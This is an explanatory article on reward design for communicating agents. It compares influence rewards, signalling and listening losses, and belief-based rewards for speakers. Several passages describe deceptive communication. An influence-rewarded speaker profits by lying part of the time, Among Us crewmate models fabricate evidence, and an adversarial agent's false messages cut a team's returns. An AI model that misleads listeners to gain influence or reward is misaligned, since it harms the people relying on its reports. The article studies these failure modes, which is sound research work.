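# Rewarding speakers for listener belief accuracy versus rewarding listener influence

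## Why give a speaker an extra reward for communicating?

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which artificial agents develop a way of signalling to one another while they learn a task. They start with a channel, some symbols with no assigned meaning, and a task reward, which the environment gives based on the outcome. They don't always develop a useful code, and sometimes leave the channel unused, so researchers often add an auxiliary objective, which is an extra reward or loss (a quantity that training reduces) aimed at the messages themselves. Researchers have since applied such rewards to language models, which already have a language and can use it to mislead.

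Some designs reward a speaker whenever its message changes what the listener does, while others reward it only when the listener ends up believing something true. A speaker can earn the reward for influence by either informing or fooling the listener, so what it does depends largely on which is easier to learn.

### The speaker, the listener and the channel

Wolitzky (2024) describes the basic situation, which comes from game theory, in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. Chance picks a state, some fact about the world, from a known range of possibilities. The speaker sees the state and sends a message. The listener sees only the message, revises its belief (the probabilities it gives to the possible states) and acts. The state and the action together determine what each side earns.

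The message itself has no direct effect on payoffs, so economists call it cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that it still has a large indirect effect, because people respond to it. A misinformed listener makes a poor choice, and if the speaker and listener want similar things, that choice hurts the speaker too. This gives the speaker enough reason to be honest at least some of the time.

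*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives about the smallest example possible. The world is in state A or B with equal probability, and both agents earn 1 if the listener's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the listener has to guess, so each agent earns 0.5 on average. If the speaker uses a different symbol for each state and the listener interprets them correctly, both agents earn 1. Swapping the symbols' meanings doesn't change the reward, so two pairs of agents that learn separately may end up with incompatible codes.

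Agents in this field usually learn their code by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. An agent tries an action, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a speaker in state A might send symbol x with probability 0.7 and symbol y with probability 0.3. If x has been earning a reward of 1 and y a reward of 0, one training step might raise the probability of x to 0.72.

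### Measuring a message in bits

Two quantities from information theory appear in nearly all the auxiliary objectives. Both are based on entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If states A and B are equally likely and the speaker's symbol matches the state nine times in ten, the symbol reduces uncertainty about the state from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the symbol always identified the state, and 0 if the symbol were chosen at random.

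KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it is zero when the two are equal. A listener who starts at 50–50 and moves to 90–10 after a message has moved by 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), which again comes to 0.53 bits. The two figures match because, for a listener who updates correctly, the mutual information between state and message is the average KL divergence between the belief after a message and the belief before it.

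Neither number depends on whether the listener's belief moves toward the truth. A listener who moves from 50–50 to 90–10 in favour of the wrong state has also moved by 0.53 bits. Even a high number doesn't guarantee that the listener can use what it learns. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) describes a speaker who sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends one message for the two extremes, 0 and 1, and another for everything in between. With 21 evenly spaced numbers, the mutual information between number and message is about 0.45 bits. But a listener who must give its best estimate of the number says 0.5 after either message, as it would have without a message.

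### Why task reward alone often fails

The task reward may not be enough to teach agents to communicate, even when communication would raise it for everyone, because they can get stuck in an outcome that game theorists call babbling. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with a job-seeker, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks each is equally likely. Rayco earns 1 for putting a high-ability Sally in a demanding job, 3 for putting a low-ability Sally in an undemanding one, and nothing for a mismatch. Sally also wants the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie.

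Suppose that Rayco ignores what Sally says. It always offers the undemanding job, which brings it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Sally might as well make random noises, and if she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is called a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap talk game has one, however closely the two sides' interests agree.

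Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd for people who share a language, since Rayco already knows what "my ability is high" means before Sally says it. Agents that start from random neural networks have no shared language. In training, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the speaker's reward depends on its message only through the listener's behaviour. If the listener does the same thing whatever message it receives, all messages earn the same reward on average and the speaker has nothing to learn from.

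In some tasks, symbols that match the state slightly better than chance may not be enough to start communication. Communication could grow from such a small match if the listener began to use the symbols, because this would reward the speaker for matching the state better still. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can fail. When the task without messages has a single best policy with no randomness in it, the listener should keep ignoring messages that are close to random.

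The dead zone can be wide, as it is in the game between Sally and Rayco. Suppose Sally's two phrases match her ability with probability p. When Rayco hears the phrase for high ability, its average payoff is p from giving her the demanding job and 3(1 − p) from giving her the undemanding one, so the demanding job is better only if p is above 3/4. Sally could improve from 50 per cent accuracy to 70 per cent and Rayco would still do best to give her the undemanding job every time. The task reward would neither reward her improvement nor stop her from sliding back. In Garrido-Merchán's two-state game there is no dead zone, because the listener starts out indifferent between its two actions and even the slightest information is worth acting on. Babbling is an equilibrium in both games, but it is much harder to leave in Sally's.

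Reinforcement learning needs agents that keep trying things, so designers often add a small bonus for entropy in the policy. This makes the problem worse, because it rewards the speaker for being unpredictable. A speaker choosing between two symbols at random has an entropy of 1 bit. At 75 per cent accuracy the entropy is 0.81 bits, and with a perfect code it is zero. Inside the dead zone the task reward is flat, so even a tiny entropy bonus pushes the speaker back towards random symbols. Eccles and colleagues report that agents often fail to use the channel at all, but that those who begin to use it meaningfully go on to find at least a locally good code. This suggests that the hard part is getting started.

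A small loss of reward from signaling can have a similar effect. In a game from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the speaker has no separate channel and must signal through its choice of action. Its best action earns a reward of 4 and its second best earns 3. The listener sees the action and guesses which of two equally likely states the speaker saw, and a correct guess adds ζ to the reward. If the speaker always takes the best action, the listener can only guess at random, and the average total is 4 + ζ/2. If the speaker uses a different action for each state and the listener understands them, the average is 3.5 + ζ. When ζ is 10, signaling gives 13.5 rather than 9, but agents that learn independently can still settle on the strategy that gives 9. A speaker that starts signaling on its own loses reward immediately and gains nothing until the listener learns to use the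 signal.

Task reward is sometimes enough. Calvano and colleagues study a speaker that learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each message in each state and favours messages with higher estimates. The state is one of 21 evenly spaced numbers, the listener replies with a number, and both receive a penalty equal to the square of the error. All 1,000 runs started from complete babbling, with messages unrelated to the state, and each ended with at least 98 per cent of the gain that full disclosure would bring. The listener's answer can change gradually, so if the speaker sends a message slightly more often in one state, the answer shifts slightly towards that state. The speaker's reward then rises slightly, which leads it to send the message in that state more often.

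The result depends on a strong assumption, that the listener knows the speaker's current policy at every step and responds perfectly to it. Two agents that are both still learning don't have this advantage. Even in this favorable setting, exploration made communication less effective. Because the speaker sometimes picks a message at random, the listener gives every message less weight and keeps its answers closer to the middle. None of the runs ended at full disclosure, including those that started there.

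Language models avoid pure babbling because their words have meanings before training begins, but task reward gives them very little information about whether any single sentence helped. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) trains models to play a version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates discuss who among them is the imposter and then vote. Apart from small rewards for chores, a crewmate is rewarded only at the end, based on whether its side won. It may have argued well and lost, or voted for the wrong player and won because the others voted correctly.

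### Five objectives compared

One way around the problem is to pass the training signal back through the channel, from the listener's network to the speaker's. Eccles and colleagues object that this effectively treats several agents as one. The alternative is to keep the agents separate and reward the speaker for something more directly tied to its message than the final outcome is.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an influence reward, which is a reward for changing what other agents do. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, introduced two terms for judging whether agents are communicating. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or what it is about to do. Positive listening means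 that an agent would behave differently if someone blanked out the messages it receives. Lowe and colleagues meant these as measurements, and Eccles and colleagues turned them into training losses.

The other two objectives concern what the listener believes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors and rewarded them for raising a simulated juror's belief in conviction. This belief-shift reward was the only reward apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Sarkar and colleagues added a belief-accuracy reward to their game, giving a crewmate more reward when its message raises the probability that the other crewmates assign to the real imposter.

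| Objective | Whom it trains | What it measures | Does the true state enter the formula? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence reward | Speaker | KL divergence between the listener's action probabilities given the message and its average action probabilities | No | Jaques and colleagues |
| Positive signalling loss | Speaker | How strongly messages depend on the speaker's observations, based on mutual information | Only through what the speaker observed | Eccles and colleagues |
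| Positive listening loss | Listener | Difference between the listener's action probabilities with messages and without them | No | Eccles and colleagues |
| Belief-shift reward | Speaker | Listener's final belief in an assigned conclusion, minus its initial belief | No | Wei and colleagues |
| Belief-accuracy reward | Speaker | Change in the probability that listeners give to the true state | Yes | Sarkar and colleagues |

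The positive signalling loss usually depends on the state indirectly, through the speaker's observations. But it doesn't depend on how the listener interprets the messages, so a code that swaps "safe" and "dangerous" scores as well as one that doesn't. Only the belief-accuracy reward compares the listener's beliefs with the truth, which requires the designer to have the correct answer during training. A game can supply that answer, since the program records who the imposter is even when the speaker doesn't know. Many questions that people ask language models don't come with an answer key.

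All of these objectives bias learning toward communication but do not guarantee it. Garrido-Merchán observes that if the listener ignores every message, the speaker's influence reward is zero whatever it sends. Babbling therefore remains an equilibrium even with the bonus, though learning may become less likely to end there.

### True messages, informative messages and true beliefs

Whether a speaker communicates well, whether the speaker tells the truth, and whether the listener ends up knowing the truth are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Rewarding a speaker for one of these does not necessarily bring about the others.

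A message is true if its ordinary meaning fits the state. It is informative if the speaker's choice of message depends on the state, so that someone who knew the speaker's policy could learn about the state from the message. Informativeness depends on the speaker's policy over many occasions, so a single message is not enough to establish it. The listener has a true belief if it gives high probability to the actual state after hearing the message.

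Suppose a buyer asks the owner of a used car whether the engine has given any trouble. The owner truthfully answers that the car passed its inspection in March, but doesn't mention that the engine failed in June. The buyer leaves with the false belief that the engine is sound. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses the word "paltering" for misleading people with truthful statements.

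The owner's answer may still be highly informative. Perhaps the owner mentions the inspection only when there has been trouble since, and otherwise says "none at all". A Bayesian listener, who updates beliefs correctly and knows how the speaker chooses messages, would conclude from a mention of the inspection that something went wrong in the summer. A credulous listener, who takes messages largely at face value, would conclude the opposite. If trouble and no trouble are equally likely, the mutual information between the engine's history and the owner's answer is one bit, regardless of how the buyer interprets the answer.

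False messages can also produce true beliefs. Sally could say "my ability is low" whenever it is high and "my ability is high" whenever it is low. Farrell and Rabin point out that this too is an equilibrium, provided that Rayco understands the code. Every message is false in plain English, but Rayco ends up with a true belief each time. The *Among Us* experiments produced a more deceptive case. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence to get the real imposter voted out. The belief-accuracy reward still rewarded them, because the other players came to believe the truth.

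When agents build a code from scratch, truth in the ordinary sense hardly applies at first, because a new symbol has no established meaning. An observer can check only whether the symbols are informative and what the listener comes to believe. With language models, an observer can also check whether a statement is true, and a speaker can fail that test by fabricating, which means making a factual claim that its evidence does not support.

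## Does rewarding influence over the listener produce useful messages?

The influence reward doesn't depend on whether a message is true. Jaques and colleagues still expected it to produce useful messages, because a listener trained only on the task should learn to ignore messages that don't help it. How far this holds depends on how the listener learns and what it finds out after acting on a message.

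### Computing the reward

The speaker trains on a mixed reward, αe + βc, where e is the task reward, c is the influence reward, and the designer chooses the weights α and β. Jaques and colleagues first defined c for actions, and an agent received it when its movements changed what another agent did. To reward messages, they replaced the speaker's action in c with the symbol it had sent one step earlier.

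In a small example loosely based on one of their games, a listener is cleaning a river and must decide whether to walk to an apple patch that it can't see. The speaker can see the patch, and sends symbol x when there are apples, which is a quarter of the time, and symbol y when there are none. The listener is partway through learning the code, and walks to the patch with probability 0.8 after x and 0.2 after y.

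Suppose the speaker sends x, and the listener then walks with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2. If the speaker had sent y instead (the counterfactual message) and nothing else had changed, those probabilities would have been 0.2 and 0.8. Weighting each case by how often the speaker sends that message gives an average walking probability of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, and so an average staying probability of 0.65. These averages are the best prediction someone could make without seeing the message. The influence reward is the KL divergence between the listener's actual probabilities and these averages: 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.35) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.65), or about 0.61 bits. The same calculation for y gives only 0.08 bits.

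In general, for a message m, listener actions a, and a listener whose view and memory are z:

c(m) = Σₐ p(a | m, z) log₂ [ p(a | m, z) / p(a | z) ]

If there are several listeners, the speaker's reward is summed over all of them. Holding z fixed matters because two agents can act alike for a reason unrelated to the message, such as both seeing the same apple. Jaques and colleagues therefore keep the listener's view and its network's internal memory the same when they swap the message.

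The link to mutual information takes one line of algebra. The average reward is the sum of p(m | z) c(m) over all messages. Since p(m | z) times p(a | m, z) is the joint probability of message and action, this sum equals

Σₘ Σₐ p(m, a | z) log₂ [ p(m, a | z) / ( p(m | z) p(a | z) ) ]

which is the definition of the mutual information between message and action. In the example it comes to 0.25 × 0.61 + 0.75 × 0.08, or about 0.21 bits. Jaques and colleagues reward each message separately, rather than paying the average, because this makes it easier for the speaker to learn which of its messages had an effect. They also tried other measures of the distance between the two sets of probabilities and found that the choice made little difference.

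The average weights the listener's response to each message by the probability that the speaker would send that message, given what the listener can see. It is easy to use the probability given what the speaker can see by mistake, and then a speaker with a perfect code would get no reward. That speaker always sends x when there are apples, so the average would be the same as the listener's response to x, and the divergence would be zero.

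If the speaker sends x when the patch is empty, the listener responds the same way and the speaker again earns 0.61 bits. Sending x earns more than sending y partly because x is rarer, so the listener's average response is closer to its response to y.

### Estimating influence without the listener's policy

This calculation requires the listener's action probabilities after messages the speaker never sent. In their first two experiments, Jaques and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the listener's network. That is possible when one program trains all the agents, but a speaker that learns separately cannot read the listener's network.

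To solve this, they gave each agent a Model of Other Agents, a second network that predicts what the others will do next from their previous actions and the agent's own view of the game. It learns by comparing its predictions with what the others actually do. To estimate its influence, the agent feeds the model the action it took and some alternatives, then compares the predictions as before.

The agent sees only part of the game, so its model can make poor predictions, which make the reward noisy. Jaques and colleagues therefore gave the reward only when the other agent was in sight. They note that this might encourage agents to stay close together. They tested the model only with influence through actions, so their evidence on messages comes from the experiment in which the program had access to the listener's network.

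### The listener can ignore useless messages

Jaques and colleagues give two reasons why influential messages should be useful. The listener can ignore a message that contains nothing valuable, and its action policy trains only on task reward, so it should come to react to a message only if reacting helps it earn more. If both are true, a speaker can gain influence only by sending information that the listener can use. They present this as a hypothesis, and it is reasonable because a listener that responds perfectly can always ignore the channel, so it can't do worse on average with the channel than without it.

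But this only guarantees the listener a minimum reward. A speaker can keep its influence while helping the listener much less than it could, and the influence reward can even favour this. Suppose that in the apple example, walking to the patch earns the listener 2 if there are apples and −1, for the lost time, if there are none. Without messages it should stay at the river, since walking would earn 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 on average. With an honest speaker it walks only when there are apples and averages 0.5. Once the listener follows the messages every time, the honest speaker's influence reward averages 0.81 bits.

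If the speaker also reports apples in a third of the cases where the patch is empty, it reports apples half the time, and half of those reports are true. Walking after a report of apples is still worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, so the listener should keep following the reports, but its average reward falls to 0.25. The speaker's influence reward rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. A speaker trained only on influence therefore gets more reward from lying some of the time than from always being honest, even though the listener fully accounts for the false reports. The listener would stop walking only if the speaker reported apples in more than two-thirds of the empty cases.

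Rewarding influence gives the speaker an incentive to lie because rarer messages earn more. With an honest speaker, a report of apples earns 2 bits and a report of no apples earns about 0.4, so a speaker looking at an empty patch would earn more by reporting apples. Adding task reward to the speaker's training could outweigh this incentive if the speaker also gains when the listener does well.

A message can also be worth heeding without making the listener better off. In the games that Jaques and colleagues used, agents can fine one another. If a symbol reliably came before a fine for any agent that stayed near the apples, a listener would do well to leave when it received the symbol, since ignoring the symbol wouldn't prevent the fine. The speaker would then have influence.

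### What the argument needs from the listener

Even that minimum depends on the listener continuing to learn. Blumenkamp and Prorok tested this assumption in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained a team of 16 agents to reach their goals on a grid without getting in each other's way, using messages to coordinate. Then they replaced one agent with a self-interested one that trained on its own task reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning.

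The new agent learned to send false messages, and the average return of the others fell from 29.1 to 8.9. When Blumenkamp and Prorok cut off its messages, the others averaged 28.0, so nearly all the damage came from what it communicated. Once the team resumed learning, its average recovered to 27.1. The speaker in this experiment had no influence reward, and its interests conflicted with the team's, so the result is evidence about listeners rather than about the reward. The argument requires that listeners be free to ignore messages, but a listener whose training has finished cannot learn to ignore them.

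Continued learning may not be enough if the learner is imperfect. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) studied messages that couldn't affect the task and contained nothing the learner couldn't already see. They proved that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it when it receives such messages, although perhaps more slowly. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because an adjustment for one situation can disturb what the network does in another. In several simple control tasks, learners did far worse when the messages came from a policy optimised over many complete training runs to hinder learning. When the speaker instead learned alongside the listener and was optimised only for the short term, the listener learned to ignore it. This second case is closer to the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, where all the agents learn at the same time.

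The listener also needs repeated encounters with the same speaker, or at least with speakers that behave alike, because it learns how useful a symbol is by acting on it many times and seeing the results. Jaques and colleagues say that a speaker in their experiments gains nothing by lying, since it would lose influence over time, but that this may not hold when agents meet only once. The apple example suggests that this claim is too strong even for repeated encounters, because a speaker can lie some of the time and keep its influence.

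Finally, the listener has to be able to tell from the outcome that the advice was bad. A listener that walks to an empty patch finds out immediately that the report was false, but one that hears there are no apples and stays at the river won't find out that there were some unless it sometimes goes to look anyway or can see the patch later. Advice against doing something is therefore harder to correct than advice in favour of it, and where the listener never learns the right answer, it can't learn from task reward which messages to trust.

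### The Cleanup and Harvest experiments

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two five-agent games where each apple an agent collects is worth 1 point. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so a group that picks too many destroys its own supply. An agent loses 1 point when it fires a beam, and any agent the beam hits loses 50. Each agent does better in the short run by leaving others to clean the river or hold back from picking, but all of them do better if they cooperate.

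In the communication experiment, each agent had one policy for acting and another for choosing a symbol at each step. The other agents received the symbol on the next step. The action policy trained only on task reward, as the argument requires, and the message policy trained on the mixed reward. The comparison agents had the same design, but their message policy trained only on task reward. Jaques and colleagues randomly searched training settings for every type of agent and reported the best setting for each, with five random seeds.

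Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected significantly more apples as a group for most of training in both games. Their final collective reward was 166 in *Cleanup* and 951 in *Harvest*, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents with no message channel. An earlier method, which penalised agents for unequal rewards and required them to see what the others earned, reached 275 and 750.

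The best setting in *Cleanup* gave the message policy no task reward (α = 0), so it trained on influence alone. Jaques and colleagues conclude that influence can be enough to train an effective message policy. Nothing in the speaker's own reward favoured helpful messages, so whatever made them helpful had to come from the listeners, whose action policies were still training on task reward. In *Harvest*, the best setting kept the task reward at full weight and added a large bonus for influence.

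Five seeds is a small sample, and picking the best setting tends to overstate any method's performance, although the comparison agents had the same advantage. The influence agents also did better when Jaques and colleagues averaged over the five best settings. In *Harvest*, they discarded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the rest can preserve the supply more easily with one fewer competitor, which inflates the group's score. As a check, they also weighted the collective reward by how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents again did best.

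A higher group score doesn't show that the messages meant anything, so Jaques and colleagues also examined the messages themselves. The influence agents matched symbols to their own actions more consistently than the comparison agents did, for example by sending a particular symbol while cleaning. The mutual information between one agent's symbol and another agent's next action was close to zero for the comparison agents. For the influence agents it was high, but only on steps where influence was at or above its average.

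An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of timesteps. Jaques and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners react only when a message is relevant to them. That is consistent with the result, and most of the time another agent's symbol probably would not change an agent's decision. However, the high coordination in high-influence timesteps is weaker evidence than it looks. Influence measures how strongly the listener's action depends on the symbol, so selecting timesteps with high influence tends to select those where symbol and action are correlated.

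### Do the listeners benefit?

Jaques and colleagues found that agents influenced more by messages tended to earn more task reward. If influence worked by fooling listeners, these agents should have earned less. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds for each game, the correlation between influence and reward was 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line relationship with influence accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in reward in *Cleanup* and 12 per cent in *Harvest*.

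This counts against the idea that speakers in these games gained influence mainly by exploiting listeners, but it doesn't show that the messages caused the higher reward. The 100 combinations differed in settings such as the learning rate, and a setting that helps an agent learn to collect apples would probably also help it learn to read symbols. Reward and influence would then rise together even if the symbols were of little use. An agent that spends its time near the apples may also earn more and face more decisions that a message could change.

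A correlation across runs is even weaker evidence about individual messages. In the apple example, the listener earns 0.25 by following a speaker that lies in a third of the empty cases, and nothing by ignoring it. Across runs with speakers like this, the most influenced listeners would earn the most, although they would have earned twice as much from honest reports. An experimenter could test whether messages help by shuffling them between episodes after training and measuring how much the listener's reward falls. Measuring how much help the speaker is withholding would require comparing the listener's reward with what it could earn if it knew what the speaker knows.

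The benefit has also been hard to reproduce in some other games. Eccles and colleagues tried rewarding influence over the listener in two fully cooperative tasks and found no significant improvement over agents without that reward.

### Influence through actions

The argument about ignoring useless messages doesn't cover physical actions. An agent that stands in a narrow passage changes where others can go, even if they ignore it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may be uncooperative, and that the result may depend on the game and on the balance between task reward and influence reward.

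The influence reward mostly helped in Jaques and colleagues' own tests. In one run of *Cleanup*, an agent with the reward moved only when it was going after an apple. Another agent, which couldn't see the apples, could tell from this movement whether there were any. The two agents had developed a simple signal without a message channel, and the researchers compare it to the dance bees use to direct one another to food. They also built a game in which one agent could either eat apples or release another agent from a box. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes. Opening the box helped the trapped agent, but it earned the reward because it greatly changed what that agent did.

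Influence through actions produced higher final scores than influence through messages, at 190 in *Cleanup* and 1,073 in *Harvest*, although the safety argument is stronger for messages. The two experiments differed in other ways, including which agents received the reward, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the channel alone.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, re-tested the action version and tried to remove the harmful kind of influence. In their example, one pursuer in a chase forces a teammate off a good route, which affects the teammate greatly but makes the prey more likely to escape. Their method uses a learned model of the game to simulate the next three steps with the action the agent took and with up to 64 alternatives, and measures how differently its teammates end up. It then multiplies this effect by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the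 team's prospects, judged by task reward alone, have just improved.

The table gives the average final return over five seeds, and higher is better in every row.

| Task | No influence reward | Reward from Jaques and colleagues | Method from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey | 34.1 | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| Cooperative Navigation | −24.5 | −23.9 | −18.8 |
| Cooperative Competitive | −2.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

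The original reward clearly helped in two of the tasks. In Cooperative Navigation the gain was small compared with the variation between seeds. When Yu and colleagues removed the multiplier from their method, the return in Predator Prey fell from 57.6 to 47.3, still above the return with the original reward. Looking only one step ahead instead of three lowered it further, to 41.8. So some of the improvement came from rewarding only influence that helped the team, and more of it from counting delayed effects.

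*PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies one agent's influence on another by the reward that the influenced agent receives, so if the influenced agent loses, its influencer loses too. A speaker with this reward would have a reason to give good advice, but it could also be rewarded when the listener reacts to a message and then does well for an unrelated reason. The scheme also requires agents to know one another's rewards, which Jaques and colleagues had set out to avoid. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), an agent tries to influence another agent's reward itself, using its own behaviour to reward or punish what others do.

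### Influence without a task, and empowerment

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) removed the task reward that Jaques and colleagues had always kept for the policy that chose actions. Two agents move around a circle, and each feels a buzz when it crosses the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a set distance. Both feel a buzz only when they cross each other directly. In one version of the reward, an agent is rewarded both for influencing the other and for being open to influence, measured by the mutual information between what one does and what the other then observes or does.

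Agents rewarded for this kind of two-way responsiveness came to prefer interacting with each other, but agents rewarded only for curiosity did not. Fernando and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments the task already gave agents a reason to communicate. Their own agents have nothing in the outside world to report, so they can establish contact but can't inform each other about anything else. This fits the argument that the listener's task is what pushes speakers towards useful content, while a reward for influence only pushes them to get a reaction.

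Another line of work rewards empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and its own future situation, usually taken at the highest level the agent could achieve. An agent has high empowerment when its choices strongly affect what happens to it. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, since it rewards one agent for control over another's actions. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, object that it rewards an agent for this control "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets".

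In their scheme, a selfish agent maximises its own empowerment and an altruistic agent maximises somebody else's. An altruistic speaker would try to give the listener more control over its own future, which is different from trying to control the listener. Shah and colleagues tested the idea in physical simulations without messages. When two mechanically linked agents each pursued their own empowerment, they cooperated if they were about equally strong. Otherwise, one dominated the other.

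Rewarding a listener's empowerment would favour some kinds of information, since a person who knows which doors are unlocked can get to more places. But empowerment measures control rather than accuracy, and increasing one agent's control can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to maximise a user's empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in between 27 and 96 per cent of the layouts. This loss was a side effect, since the bystander's empowerment wasn't part of the assistant's reward.

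## What do rewards for varied messages and responsive listeners achieve?

The influence reward doesn't require a speaker's messages to reflect anything it has seen, and the speaker can't learn from the reward until the listener reacts. Eccles and colleagues addressed these two problems separately, with a positive signalling loss for the speaker and a positive listening loss for the listener. They built on work by Lowe and colleagues, who had found that agents can develop positive signalling while their listeners ignore the messages.

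### Messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both agents act simultaneously. Each agent has a payoff table that gives its reward for every combination of actions. Both agents can see the two tables, and their interests only partly align. Before acting, each agent sends the other a symbol. The agents were trained only on the game's rewards, with no bonus for communicating.

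When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to communicate, probably because each could adapt to what the other usually did. When every round had new random payoffs, an agent's symbol began to predict its own next action. The mutual information between the two, called speaker consistency, was about 0.29 bits in games with two actions per agent and 0.78 bits in games with eight, compared with close to zero for random symbols. Plots of the policies also seemed to show one agent clearly announcing its next move.

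Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the listener. The original symbols still predicted the sender's actions about as well as before, although they could no longer affect anyone. The agents' rewards also hardly changed.

The correlation arose because each agent used the same inner layers to choose its action and its symbol. As an agent learns to choose good actions, those layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions, so even an untrained symbol output tends to produce different symbols before different actions. Speaker consistency stayed high when the researchers didn't train the symbol output, and fell sharply when they used a separate network for symbols.

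These symbols contained information about the sender's next move, but a listener had little reason to use them because it could already see the sender's payoffs. Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the sender's action, and the network did about as well without the message as with it.

### Measuring whether a message changes behaviour

To test whether a listener uses messages, Lowe and colleagues change the message and check whether the listener's behaviour changes. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, is essentially what Jaques and colleagues used as a reward. Lowe and colleagues calculate it separately for each game and average over 1,000 games.

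Mutual information is zero when messages have no effect, but the published figures have a floor equal to the natural logarithm of the number of messages. Only the excess over that floor indicates influence. In the two-action games, which had four messages, the average was 1.408 and the floor was 1.386. In the eight-action games, the average equalled the floor of 2.303. The agents that seemed to be announcing their moves therefore had almost no effect on each other.

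Doing the calculation separately for each game matters. Suppose one agent always announces its next action truthfully, and the other always picks the best response. With random payoffs, the best response to a given announcement varies from game to game. Pooled over many games, the announcement and the response therefore look unrelated, even though the listener relies on the announcement every time. Jaques and colleagues used a pooled measure to compare symbols with other agents' actions, so the near-zero score of their comparison agents doesn't prove that those agents ignored messages.

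Another useful test is to compare rewards with and without a channel, but Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch under each condition. Cutting off the messages after training can make a neural network fail because it has never received that input, even if the messages contained nothing useful. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures listening by the gain in reward from communication. It also gives one clear example, in which an agent finds prey and broadcasts, and on the next step another agent that can't see turns round and heads for the prey.

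The size of the listener's network weights on its message inputs is weaker evidence of listening than the causal measure. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) uses both, and reports that these weights grew as the agents' success rose above what they could achieve without communicating. Weights of zero would prove that messages have no effect, but Lowe and colleagues found sizeable message weights in agents that almost entirely ignored messages.

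### A loss for varied messages

The signalling loss that Eccles and colleagues designed starts from the mutual information between the speaker's message m and its history x, which is everything it has seen, received and done so far:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H(m) is the overall entropy of the speaker's messages, which is highest when the speaker uses all its symbols equally often. H(m | x) is the entropy that remains once the history x is known, which is zero when the history determines the symbol. If a speaker uses each of four symbols a quarter of the time and always sends the same symbol for a given history, H(m) − H(m | x) reaches its maximum of 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

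Both terms are easy to estimate. The speaker's network outputs a probability for each symbol at each step, which gives H(m | x) exactly for that step. Averaging those probabilities over a batch of episodes gives an estimate of how often the speaker uses each symbol, and therefore of H(m).

Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues hypothesise two reasons. At the maximum, the speaker has no randomness left in any given situation, and the slope of the entropy is infinite, which can disrupt a method that learns by following slopes. The infinite slope may matter less than it sounds, because the function that normally turns a network's outputs into probabilities flattens out near certainty and cancels the effect.

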